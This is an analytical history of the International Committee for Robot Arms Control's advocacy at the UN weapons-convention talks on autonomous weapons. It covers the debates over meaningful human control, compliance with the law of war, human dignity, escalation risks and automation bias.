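# The International Committee for Robot Arms Control at the UN talks on autonomous weapons

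## How ICRAC was founded and reached the UN talks, 2009–2013

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a non-governmental organisation of academics that argues for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Four scholars founded it in 2009. Its members include computer scientists, roboticists, lawyers, political scientists and philosophers. Since November 2013, ICRAC has put its case to governments at the United Nations in Geneva.

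ICRAC's initials differ by one letter from those of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and both bodies speak at the same meetings. The Red Cross is a far older humanitarian organisation, with a special role under the Geneva Conventions and its own position on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *2013 Meeting of States Parties* (2013), a list of speakers at the meeting where ICRAC made its debut, lists the two separately, with ICRAC among the campaigners.

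ICRAC represents no government and has no vote. In Geneva it can only argue its case and offer expertise to delegations that want it, so its statements are the main record of what it asked of states and why. They matter beyond the group because the question ICRAC pressed from the start, how much control people must keep over the use of force, became the central question in the states' talks.

### A treaty built to take additions

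The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that had 117 member states in late 2013. The convention itself contains general provisions on how states join and add to it. The rules about weapons are in five annexed protocols, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. Any member may propose another protocol at any time, and ICRAC and its allies hoped for a sixth, on autonomous weapons.

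CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol or even a programme of meetings. Non-governmental groups may speak but not vote, and states can make them leave. Reaching Critical Will reported that at a meeting in 2023, observers had to leave on the last day, and states discussed the next mandate for the autonomous-weapons talks in private.

Campaigners still had a good reason to try the CCW, because in 1995 its members had adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, cites it as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. The landmine and cluster-munition treaties, by contrast, came only after those weapons had maimed civilians for decades. In 2015 the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Communications of the ACM that, as a result of the ban, no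 arms company sells such lasers, and that he wanted the same for autonomous weapons.

The analogy between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons has limits. A blinding laser is a recognisable weapon that damages eyesight, whereas autonomy is a way of running a weapon, and engineers can build it into a missile, a boat or a tank. Protocol IV also bans only the use and transfer of blinding lasers, while campaigners were asking states to ban the development and production of autonomous weapons as well.

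ICRAC has also relied on the Martens Clause, a principle of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Where no treaty rule covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause is attractive because it applies even to weapons too new for any protocol to cover. In *ICRAC closing statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, the political scientist Matthew Bolton (2015), speaking for the group, argued that a pre-emptive ban would honour the clause. But there is no agreed way to determine what the public conscience requires. Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, conceded at the same meeting that public opinion is not equivalent to public conscience. In his view, a poll counts as evidence only if the pollster can connect people's answers to their underlying moral values.

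### Sheffield and Berlin

The four founders met in Sheffield in September 2009, with one joining electronically, after reading each other's papers. According to *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), autonomous weapons had been in the plans of all the US forces since the early 2000s, and governments were not discussing the consequences internationally.

The founders came from different fields. Noel Sharkey, who became ICRAC's chair, was a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics and of public engagement at Sheffield. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher in Dortmund, had studied how to verify disarmament agreements. Asaro was a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York who had also worked on neural networks and robot vision. Robert Sparrow worked at a bioethics centre at Monash University in Australia.

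ICRAC's short *Mission Statement* (2009) calls only for the international community to "urgently commence a discussion" about arms control for military robots. A ban on autonomous weapons was one of five subjects the founders proposed. They also wanted states to consider whether robots make it easier to start a war, whether to limit the range and armament of remotely operated systems, and whether to ban nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robot weapons in space. This was traditional arms control: Altmann explained in a publication of the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that the aim was to prevent an unconstrained arms race, and that the important arms-producing states would have to agree on mutual limits and ways to verify them.

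A workshop that ICRAC held in Berlin on 20–22 September 2010 produced a more exact document, the Berlin Statement, according to *Arms Control for Robots*, a page by the Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, which helped pay for the workshop. The Berlin Statement called it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and said at least one person must be personally and legally responsible for each such decision. These decisions included killing, injuring or incapacitating a person, starting combat between military units, and starting a war.

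The signatories allowed exceptions for automation that has long been customary in weapons and for cases where automation is necessary to protect human life from an immediate threat. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles would presumably qualify. The signatories did not accept military necessity as an excuse, including the argument that robots must be free to fire on their own because they would otherwise lose to robots that are. They considered it a benefit if the rule made armed robots less effective, particularly against each other.

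The Berlin group also wanted limits on the range, payload and endurance of remotely piloted armed vehicles, on the number a state could field, and on very small ones. The text passed by majority vote, and 21 participants signed it. Others disagreed with the wording, the ethics or the political strategy, and some could not sign because of where they worked. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had both signed, wrote in a 2013 journal issue edited by ICRAC's founders that a blanket ban would face problems in defining autonomy and verifying what a robot can do. They suggested that the US president begin with an executive order limiting American systems.

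When ICRAC spoke in Geneva, its statement no longer called for limits on remotely piloted drones. The most likely reason is the influence of the groups it had begun working with.

### Scientists in a humanitarian coalition

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation concerned with harm from weapons, approached ICRAC early on. He had taken part in the efforts to ban landmines and cluster munitions. In February 2012 Human Rights Watch also contacted ICRAC to ask how the committee's concerns related to international humanitarian law. That October the three organisations met in New York with the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, an association for scientists concerned with weapons and war, and agreed to form a coalition. Altmann and colleagues name these six, but Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to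 launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) gives the number of founders as seven and the date as 19 October.

The coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in London on 23 April 2013. Its nine-member steering committee also included Mines Action Canada, the Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign. It called for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which did not cover drones controlled by a human pilot. By November, the campaign represented 44 organisations in 22 countries, according to *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement* (Wareham, 2013).

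ICRAC was thus one of several co-founders, and most of the campaign's experience of getting treaties came from the others. Human Rights Watch had worked on the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and Jody Williams of the Nobel Women's Initiative had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her part in the landmine treaty. But they lacked people who built robots. At the launch Sharkey told reporters that these weapons were computer-directed systems, not "Terminator"-style machines with a will of their own. He said an enemy could hack, jam, spoof or fool them, and that using them against an adaptive opponent would be a grave military error. This argument about whether the weapons work was addressed to soldiers as much as to humanitarians, and it carries more weight from a roboticist than from a human rights lawyer.

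On 16 October 2013, four weeks before the CCW meeting, Sharkey (2013) announced in *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* that 272 engineers, roboticists, computer scientists and others in related fields had signed the Scientists' Call, which demanded a ban. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and James Hendler, a former member of the US Air Force's science advisory board.

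The signatories placed the burden of proof on the weapons' supporters. They saw no clear scientific evidence that robots had, or would have in the foreseeable future, the ability to identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionate force. Progress in the signatories' own field could supply that evidence and so weaken this argument. They added that nobody can predict what will happen when devices running complex algorithms meet one another, and that the result might be an escalating conflict. The Call's other claim, that people must not delegate decisions about violent force to machines, does not depend on how good the machines are. ICRAC named China and Russia among the states advanced in developing autonomous weapons, but neither appears in its list of the signatories' 37 countries.

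### Where "meaningful human control" came from

ICRAC and most of the campaign now call their central demand "meaningful human control", which means that people must keep real, informed control over each attack, not just give nominal approval. Article 36 coined the phrase in an April 2013 paper on British policy.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* starts from a contradiction between two government positions. A minister had assured parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described the move from a drone that reports a target to one that fires on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step". Under the note, such firing would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. The two positions could be held together only because "human control" meant so little, since some human always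 sets some of a mission's parameters. Article 36 therefore asked for stricter requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a target, and the likely effects of the attack. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

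The demand applied to individual attacks. A second paper, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), explains why. In this memorandum, the organisation asked CCW delegates to picture a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. The organisation then discussed a weapon already in use, the sensor-fused munition. A commander chooses an area and launches the munition, which searches that area for, say, the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine and strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus might also match. Control over such a weapon depends on how the makers define a target, how large the search area is and how long the search lasts. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander can know what else is there and apply the law. The commander can know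 less as the area grows or the search gets longer.

ICRAC's Berlin Statement warned about the loss of human control before the term "meaningful human control" came into use. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points to that warning but credits the term to Article 36. Moyes's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) also credits Article 36. Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, and Bolton was both ICRAC's membership secretary and an adviser to Article 36.

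Heather Roff, a philosopher who was in ICRAC in 2013, later developed the idea with Moyes. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she writes that he privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to the negotiating table. That helps explain both its appeal and its vagueness. UNIDIR observed that some people would take control to mean a human decision on every target, while others would be satisfied with a reliable design. More than a dozen years into the talks, a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blamed a major part of the deadlock on states' insistence on the phrase.

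### Geneva, November 2013

The debate over autonomous weapons reached the UN as a human rights issue. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria on lethal autonomous robots. France chaired the CCW's annual meeting that November, and on the 11th its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

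Bolton spoke for ICRAC on 14 November, its first statement in an official diplomatic forum. He welcomed the French proposal, cited the Scientists' Call, and urged states to be guided by humanity and the public conscience, the terms of the Martens Clause, as well as by concerns about arms races. He said that every policy on these weapons had to rest on "meaningful human deliberation and control over the use of violence". His allies used different wording that day. Human Rights Watch (2013) wanted meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions", and Article 36 (2013) wanted states to define such control for individual attacks. The differences matter because a general's decision to launch a campaign could be enough to count as control over "the use of violence".

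ICRAC also proposed four changes to the mandate in writing. It wanted to remove the word "lethal", arguing that weapons meant only to injure could still cause unnecessary suffering and that systems that attack only equipment could destabilise a crisis if they interacted unexpectedly. It objected that the phrase "emerging technologies" would discourage states from examining weapons they already had. It preferred a formal Group of Governmental Experts to an informal meeting, and wanted five days rather than three.

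States adopted the mandate by consensus at 16:48 on 15 November. Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, reports that Cuba had tried to delete the reference to emerging technologies, but Israel and the United States refused, and that China then unsuccessfully suggested adding "existing" ones. The mandate kept the word "lethal" and the informal format. States lengthened the meeting from three days to four, 13–16 May 2014, but Gandenberger does not connect the extra day with ICRAC.

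The group got what it wanted on the larger point, and Sharkey called the decision "the first rung of the international ladder". Two days after the 2014 meeting closed, Sharkey (2014) declared in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the first part of the founding mission was complete because states had begun the discussion.

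## The arguments for a ban at the expert meetings, 2014–2016

States held the discussion that ICRAC had called for at three informal expert meetings in Geneva, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. ICRAC now pressed them to negotiate a ban. In ICRAC's closing statement of May 2014, Frank Sauer called for an absolute and pre-emptive ban, though he accepted that it might allow some purely defensive automated systems.

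ICRAC's speakers gave three reasons for a ban: machines cannot reliably obey the law of armed conflict, leaving the decision to kill to a machine violates human dignity, and autonomous weapons would make the world less secure. Sharkey later gave the clearest account of all three in ICRAC's general statement of August 2018.

### Obeying the law

International humanitarian law requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians, and not to attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. ICRAC argued, as the Scientists' Call had, that no existing or foreseeable machine can reliably make these judgements, and that states should not field a weapon unless they can be sure it will comply with the law. If both claims are right, states should not field autonomous weapons, at least until the evidence changes.

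The claim about machines had wide support at the time. On 16 April 2015 ICRAC's Guglielmo Tamburrini told delegates that the computer scientists and roboticists at the meeting agreed that no foreseeable autonomous weapon could meet the law's demands as well as "an experienced human commander". He cited machines' weak perception and reasoning, and the difficulty of predicting how adaptive systems will behave. The Red Cross had heard much the same a year earlier from 13 independent experts and officials of 21 states. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) describes the robots of the day as unable to work outside simple environments.

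By 2018 some delegates expected the technology to catch up. Sharkey replied that there was "absolutely no evidence for that" and that states "must not rely on hopeware". He pointed to the biases then appearing in commercial face recognition, and warned that states that had invested heavily would find it hard to turn back once the humanitarian crises began.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected to this kind of argument in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), asking what would happen to a ban based on today's technology if the technology improved. The sensors that let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. CNAS still wanted people involved in decisions to kill, but its reason was that the law places its duties on people, regardless of what machines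 can do.

ICRAC's conclusion also went further than its evidence supported. Some participants at the Red Cross meeting argued that a weapon can comply with the law if it performs a simple task in a predictable place, as some existing weapons do. Others doubted that armies would keep such weapons within those limits. That worry is reasonable, but it supports strict rules on where a weapon may operate and what it may attack as much as it supports a total ban.

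### Arkin's robots and Roff's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that machines might one day follow the law better than soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, and a frightened soldier may shoot before he knows what he is shooting at. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until there is no doubt about the target, even if that means losing the robot. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and faster. Arkin worked on an "ethical governor", software that checks proposed attacks against coded legal rules and blocks those that violate them. He did not think existing robots were good enough, and he preferred a moratorium to a ban. If he is right about future robots, a permanent ban would lead to civilian deaths that they would have prevented.

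Heather Roff answered the point about emotions in ICRAC's legal statement of 15 May 2014. She argued that if everyone assumes the machine is rational and follows the law, any killing it carries out will count as either reasonable or accidental, and nobody will face moral or criminal judgement. She also objected to the suggestion that robots are preferable because they do not rape, because rape in war has often been an instrument of state policy, and a robot without hatred would presumably still carry out a hateful government's orders.

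Roff's reply is a good warning against trusting the machine, but it does not show that Arkin's robots would kill more civilians than soldiers do. Sauer gave a better answer in his closing statement, arguing that people and computers work best together, with people always in control of targeting. Like a robot, a remote operator is not in danger and can use the same sensors. Software like Arkin's could block a person's unlawful shot without being able to fire on its own. The case for removing the person then depends on situations where a person cannot take part because the enemy has jammed the radio link or there is too little time.

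Arkin compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave under fire, while Tamburrini compared them with an experienced commander. A robot could therefore do better than the soldiers but worse than the commander. The choice of comparison matters most for proportionality, which soldiers under fire seldom have to judge for themselves.

### Whether existing law is enough

Other opponents of a ban relied on existing law rather than on predictions about how good robots would become. They held that humanitarian law already governs every weapon, including new ones. In their view, it is already illegal to use a weapon in a setting where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and there is no legal reason to ban one that can tell them apart where an army plans to use it. States also have a duty to review the legality of new weapons before adopting them, so a careful review should catch the illegal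 ones.

The United States based its position on these reviews. In November 2014, Michael Meier (2014) said in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that it was premature to decide where the talks should lead, and proposed that states develop best practices for reviewing autonomous weapons. In April 2015, the US delegation (2015) added that any use of these weapons would have to comply with applicable law, including human rights law in policing and border control. A few states wanted future talks to cover only transparency and weapons reviews. Human Rights Watch said at a side event that month that this would not be enough.

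Bolton said the next day, 17 April, that ICRAC considered better reviews crucial but not enough. Engineers work within rules that states set, so states had to make human control a binding requirement. Sharkey also questioned, in ICRAC's statement of November 2014, how anyone could effectively review a weapon whose behaviour is inherently unpredictable. The Red Cross reported that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. States could develop such methods, which is roughly what the Americans were proposing, but until they did, a promise to review the weapons was worth little.

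Roff raised a separate legal objection about who would be held responsible for a crime. A commander is criminally liable for crimes by subordinates under her effective control if she knows or should know of the crimes and fails to prevent or punish them. Roff pointed out that this rule makes commanders liable for the acts of people, not weapons. Nobody can punish a weapon, and Roff thought effective control over a learning system was impossible because its behaviour is probabilistic.

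Roff's argument rules out one route to a conviction. Commanders who knowingly send a weapon where it will kill civilians are responsible for their own acts, and the Red Cross listed state responsibility and manufacturers' liability as further routes. A gap remains, however, because if nobody foresaw what the weapon would do, a court may find no individual with the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires. Roff also overstated the case when she called autonomous systems unpredictable by definition. ICRAC's own definition covers any weapon that picks its own targets, and some of those follow simple fixed rules.

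### Dignity

ICRAC called its moral argument the most fundamental. It held that killing a person can be justified only if whoever decides on it recognises the victim as a human being and reflects on the value of that life and the reasons for ending it, and that a machine can do neither. Sharkey concluded in 2018 that killing is justified only if a person has made the decision. He anticipated the objection that people write the software, and answered that the results it later calculates are not their decisions. He also expected the reply that someone may be accountable for the death, but argued that accountability alone does not give the victim the respect they were owed.

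Because the argument is about dignity, it applies to more than killing. Sauer thought that letting machines decide to use force to coerce people, even nonlethal force, offended human dignity and threatened democracy. Jürgen Altmann, in ICRAC's opening statement of May 2014, asked states to consider policing and border control as well as war. Mark Gubrud, a guest who gave ICRAC's opening statement of April 2015, asked the same.

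Much lawful killing would fail the same test. A gunner who shells a map reference sees none of the people he kills. ICRAC can answer that a person thought about that attack, at that place and time. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also given some thought to its use, so ICRAC has to explain how specific the human decision must be. It worked on this in the following years, when it set out its conditions for human control.

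Arkin's supporters can also object that, if robots did kill fewer civilians, a ban would let more civilians die so that humans keep making the decision to kill. Some people will accept that, as they accept a ban on torture even where torture might save lives. Others will not, and no experiment with robots could settle the disagreement.

### Asaro, Horowitz and the polls

ICRAC also appealed to the Martens Clause, which refers to the "dictates of the public conscience". In 2013, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had asked a thousand Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons and why. She wrote in Good Authority that a majority across the political spectrum opposed them.

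Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, presented a different kind of survey to the 2015 expert meeting and published it as *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He asked some people a question much like Carpenter's, with no context, and gave others a scenario first, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Without a scenario, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons more useful. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put autonomous weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

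Asaro replied from the floor on 16 April 2015, in ICRAC's second statement on overarching issues. He argued that Horowitz had confused people's views on autonomy with their wish to protect their own troops. He preferred a survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian think tank, because it had offered people remotely operated weapons as an alternative and asked for their reasons. He said that overwhelming majorities in several countries gave the same main reason for rejecting the weapons, that it was wrong for machines to make life and death decisions.

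The Open Roboethics initiative published the final results that November in *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015). About 1,000 people from more than 50 countries had taken part. If their country went to war, 71% would not support using autonomous weapons over remotely operated ones, and 56% said that nobody should develop or use autonomous weapons. No single reason for rejecting them drew more than 34% of answers. The 67% reported as favouring a complete ban had chosen "all of the above" when asked which types they would most want to prohibit if some types were going to be banned, so the figure is weaker evidence of support for a ban than it appears. Anyone could take the survey online, so the participants may have cared more about the subject than most people do.

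After Horowitz published, Carpenter (2016) complained in *how not to measure the public conscience* that Horowitz had tested only scenarios that favoured the weapons, and none in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians. Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, so he had tested how firm their opposition was. He suspected that unfavourable scenarios would increase it. He denied trying to measure the public conscience, and agreed with Asaro that opinion is only one part of it.

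Horowitz's experiment fairly tested whether context changes people's answers, and it does. Asaro's complaint would be decisive only if Horowitz had presented the results as a measure of what people think about autonomy itself. But a change of answer under pressure shows only that other considerations can outweigh a moral objection, not that the person has none. Later polling found more opposition than Horowitz did. Ipsos (2019), in an online survey of 26 countries for the campaign, found 61% opposed and 22% in support, though support reached 50% in India. These polls show that many people dislike the weapons, but they cannot show that the public conscience forbids them, because there is no agreed test of it.

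### When rival machines meet

The security argument owes most to Altmann, the physicist among ICRAC's founders. He set out its core on 15 April 2015, and it goes as follows:

1. Complex software contains errors even when a single team builds it and works well together.
2. Rival countries' weapons come from teams that do not cooperate. Each team keeps its software secret and designs it to exploit every opportunity once fighting starts, or seems about to start.
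3. So nobody can predict how the two sides' weapons will react to each other.
4. Once fighting begins, it may be too fast and complex for people to step in, and neither side will want to risk losing the battle by holding back.
5. The machines may therefore start a war, or escalate one, without anyone having chosen it.

Altmann gave an example a year later, in ICRAC's second security statement of April 2016. Two countries are in a severe crisis, and their swarms of armed robots are operating close together. Either swarm could destroy the other in seconds, so each has to react almost instantly. One system mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and attacks, and the other side's swarm counterattacks. Even without such a mistake, a government that thinks war is coming has a strong reason to strike first.

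Altmann complained that the 2015 session on humanitarian law had dealt almost entirely with conduct within war (*jus in bello*) and had overlooked the law on going to war (*jus ad bellum*). In his example, both swarms might obey every rule on targeting and hit only each other. But a state may normally use force on its own only in self-defence against an armed attack, and a glint of sunlight is not one. Altmann asked whether a war could be just if it had no "human moral or political cause". He did not answer the question, and the law on going to war does not regulate which weapons a state may own. Still, he had identified a danger that a review of one weapon's accuracy would miss. In ICRAC's first security statement of April 2016, Sharkey added the practical point that no weapons review can test how a swarm will behave against an enemy's secret software.

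Altmann admitted that nobody could calculate the probability of such a war or simulate one. He thought it plausible enough to act on, and noted that similar fears had helped to produce the treaties limiting nuclear weapons. States might reduce the danger without a ban by keeping their forces apart or building in delays. But building in delays would sacrifice the speed that makes the weapons attractive, and a state would need to trust its rival to build in delays too. The argument is also weaker when only one side has autonomous weapons.

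ICRAC had other security worries. Sharkey warned in November 2014 that countries tend to imagine the advantage a new weapon will bring and forget that their rivals will build it too. The result would be an arms race towards weapons that react faster than humans can. In 2018 he added that the weapons would spread to groups that no legal framework holds to account, and that they would lower the threshold for using force. ICRAC gave little argument for this last point. The usual reasoning is that leaders go to war more easily if fewer of their own soldiers will die, but that applies equally to remotely piloted drones, which the campaign was not trying to ban.

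Some states worried that a ban would hold back civilian robotics. Altmann replied in ICRAC's opening statement of April 2016 that the ban on blinding lasers had not harmed DVD players, and that biotechnology was thriving although biological weapons were illegal. He is probably right about innovation, but his examples do not solve the harder problem of checking that nobody has moved civilian software into a weapon.

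### What better AI changes

Tamburrini told delegates in 2015 that the concerns about global stability would persist even if autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. ICRAC's case as a whole therefore does not depend on the abilities of machines, but its legal argument largely does, and AI has advanced enormously since the expert meetings. The Red Cross's experts described machines as incapable of complex reasoning, which is no longer true, and no one can now dismiss the prospect of better target recognition as "hopeware".

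This progress does not prove Arkin right. An enemy will disguise soldiers as civilians and try to fool the sensors, and strong performance elsewhere does not show how well a weapon would handle such deception. Proportionality is even harder to test, because there is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. But ICRAC can no longer base the legal argument on a general claim about the limits of AI. It has to show that particular weapons fail in particular conditions, and a ban based on those failures may have to be lifted if engineers fix them. Technical progress does less to weaken Roff's worry about criminal responsibility, because a very capable system that learns may be no easier for its commander to predict.

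Better AI weakens the security argument in one way and strengthens it in another. A good system is less likely to mistake sunlight for a rocket, but it is also more useful, which increases the incentive to race. Two excellent systems built in secret to defeat each other have also still not been tested against each other.

The moral argument depends least on technology, though Sharkey's version relies on the claim that machines cannot understand what it means to end a life. Someone who expects AI to gain that understanding could accept the rest of his reasoning and still reject his conclusion. Asaro kept the claim when he restated the dignity argument in 2025. ICRAC could drop it and argue only that people must answer to one another for killing, no matter how wise machines become.

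## What human control should require: the governmental expert sessions, 2017–2019

The Group of Governmental Experts, the formal body ICRAC had asked for in 2013, first met in November 2017 and held two sessions in each of the next two years. ICRAC's speakers now spent less time defining autonomous weapons and more time discussing what a person must do before a weapon fires.

### From defining autonomy to specifying control

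States had never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No such weapon existed, so under this definition there was nothing yet to ban. A House of Lords committee called the definition out of step with the one other countries used, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) note in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a working paper for ICRAC.

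Other delegates wanted to discuss artificial intelligence in general. On 10 April 2018 Sharkey objected, in a statement for ICRAC, that this would take the talks "down the rabbit hole of AI". He thought the test should be whether people have left a machine to perform the two critical functions, selecting a target and applying force to it, whatever computing technique it uses. He took this test from the Red Cross. The Red Cross (2016) had defended its broad definition by arguing that it covers some weapons already in service, so states can study what makes those acceptable.

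The next day Sharkey argued, in what he called a pedantic note, that it makes no sense to discuss meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, because a weapon under such control is no longer autonomous. Thompson Chengeta, also speaking for ICRAC, had made the same point more diplomatically on 9 April, when he called human control over the critical functions and a ban on fully autonomous weapons "two sides of the same coin". If the law requires a person to control the choice of target and the use of force, it also prohibits weapons that select targets and use force on their own, so ICRAC could ask for control without giving up the ban.

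The focus on human control was good politics. In July 2018, Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a pre-emptive ban, whereas almost every state that spoke at the April session had stressed the need for human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that people without technical knowledge can understand the idea of control, and that negotiators can bargain over how much to require.

The word "control" was still vague. In 2018, all five permanent members of the Security Council accepted that people must stay involved to some extent, but major military powers, including the United States, still opposed a treaty requiring it. Chengeta's two sides match only if "control" means control over each attack.

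### The three conditions

ICRAC told states what it meant by control in April 2018, in August 2018 and again in March 2019, in almost the same words each time. Sharkey, Elke Schwarz and Asaro took turns to deliver the statements. They set three conditions for every attack:

1. The commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and its context, and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning.
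2. That person thinks actively about the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm is likely.
3. There is a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

The conditions follow the duties of an attacker under international humanitarian law. An attacker needs awareness to tell a barracks from a school and time to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The law also requires an attacker to call off an attack on discovering that the target is civilian, which requires a way to stop it. ICRAC did not specify how late in an attack stopping it must be possible. Nobody can recall an artillery shell in flight, so for many weapons the ability to abort can only mean being able to stop before firing.

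ICRAC was also inconsistent about how strict the conditions were. In 2018 Sharkey and Schwarz told delegates that control should "ideally" meet them. A working paper ICRAC brought to the April session called much the same list "necessary conditions". In 2019 Asaro offered them as a good starting point for discussion. A state that accepted the conditions only as an ideal or a starting point could still field weapons that did not meet them.

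### Why a quick approval is not enough

The working paper *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) bases the demand for time to deliberate on a psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning is good for riding a bicycle but bad for judging targets, because people who rely on it settle on one interpretation, suppress doubt and do not ask what evidence is missing. At a glance, people loading muckrakes onto a truck can look like fighters loading rifles. A man firing a gun may seem hostile until somebody looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. Deliberation can correct these mistakes, but stress and hurry easily disrupt it.

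People in a hurry also tend to accept what a computer suggests, ignoring evidence against it or never looking for any. Psychologists call this automation bias. With this in mind, Sharkey graded five levels of control, adapted from engineering research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | The ideal |
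| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks | Unacceptable |

The rejection of level 3 is the most surprising, since human approval sounds like a safeguard. Sharkey's evidence was an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, appears to describe the same experiment. The researchers gave 64 students a printed table of missiles and targets and asked them to circle the best missile to send to a new target. Each student did this once without help and once with a computer recommendation that ranked three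 candidate missiles. For half of the students, the recommendation was wrong because they had received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account.

The students decided faster with the recommendations (p < 0.001). Their overall accuracy was not significantly different (p = 0.222), but those given a wrong recommendation did significantly worse than those given a right one (p = 0.024). This is evidence of automation bias, but fairly weak support for Sharkey's verdict on level 3. The students were choosing missiles rather than targets, in an exercise on paper. They also picked from a ranked list, which is closer to level 2, the level Sharkey would accept, though he warned that people tend to take the top option on such a list.

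An older experiment found a stronger effect. Linda Skitka and colleagues had 80 students fly a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). Cummings (2006) reports in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that 39 of 40 participants made errors by following wrong automated advice, although they could have checked it. In a later study, Skitka's team found that people made fewer such errors when they had to justify their decisions.

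Soldiers may do better than students. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians and paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested. Training may explain the difference, but so may timing, since the civilians took the survey three years earlier. Participants also answered before seeing any advice, whereas an operator at level 3 sees the computer's answer first, which is probably harder to resist.

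Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when the aid is consistently accurate, so operators may become worse at checking AI as it improves. Fewer attacks might still go wrong, because the AI itself would make fewer errors. If a program errs in 10% of cases and its operator catches half the errors, 5% of cases end in a mistake. If a better program errs in 1% of cases and its operator catches none, only 1% do. The research supports ICRAC's claim that human approval is often a poor check, but it does not show that a person deciding alone would make fewer mistakes.

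At level 4, the attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. Sharkey argued that this undermines the presumptions in humanitarian law that protect civilians. His example was the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. He and Cummings date the shootdowns to 2004, but the army report she cites is from 2003. The crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. According to Cummings, they also had confusing displays and too little training, so lack of time was not the only cause.

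### Control in use and control by design

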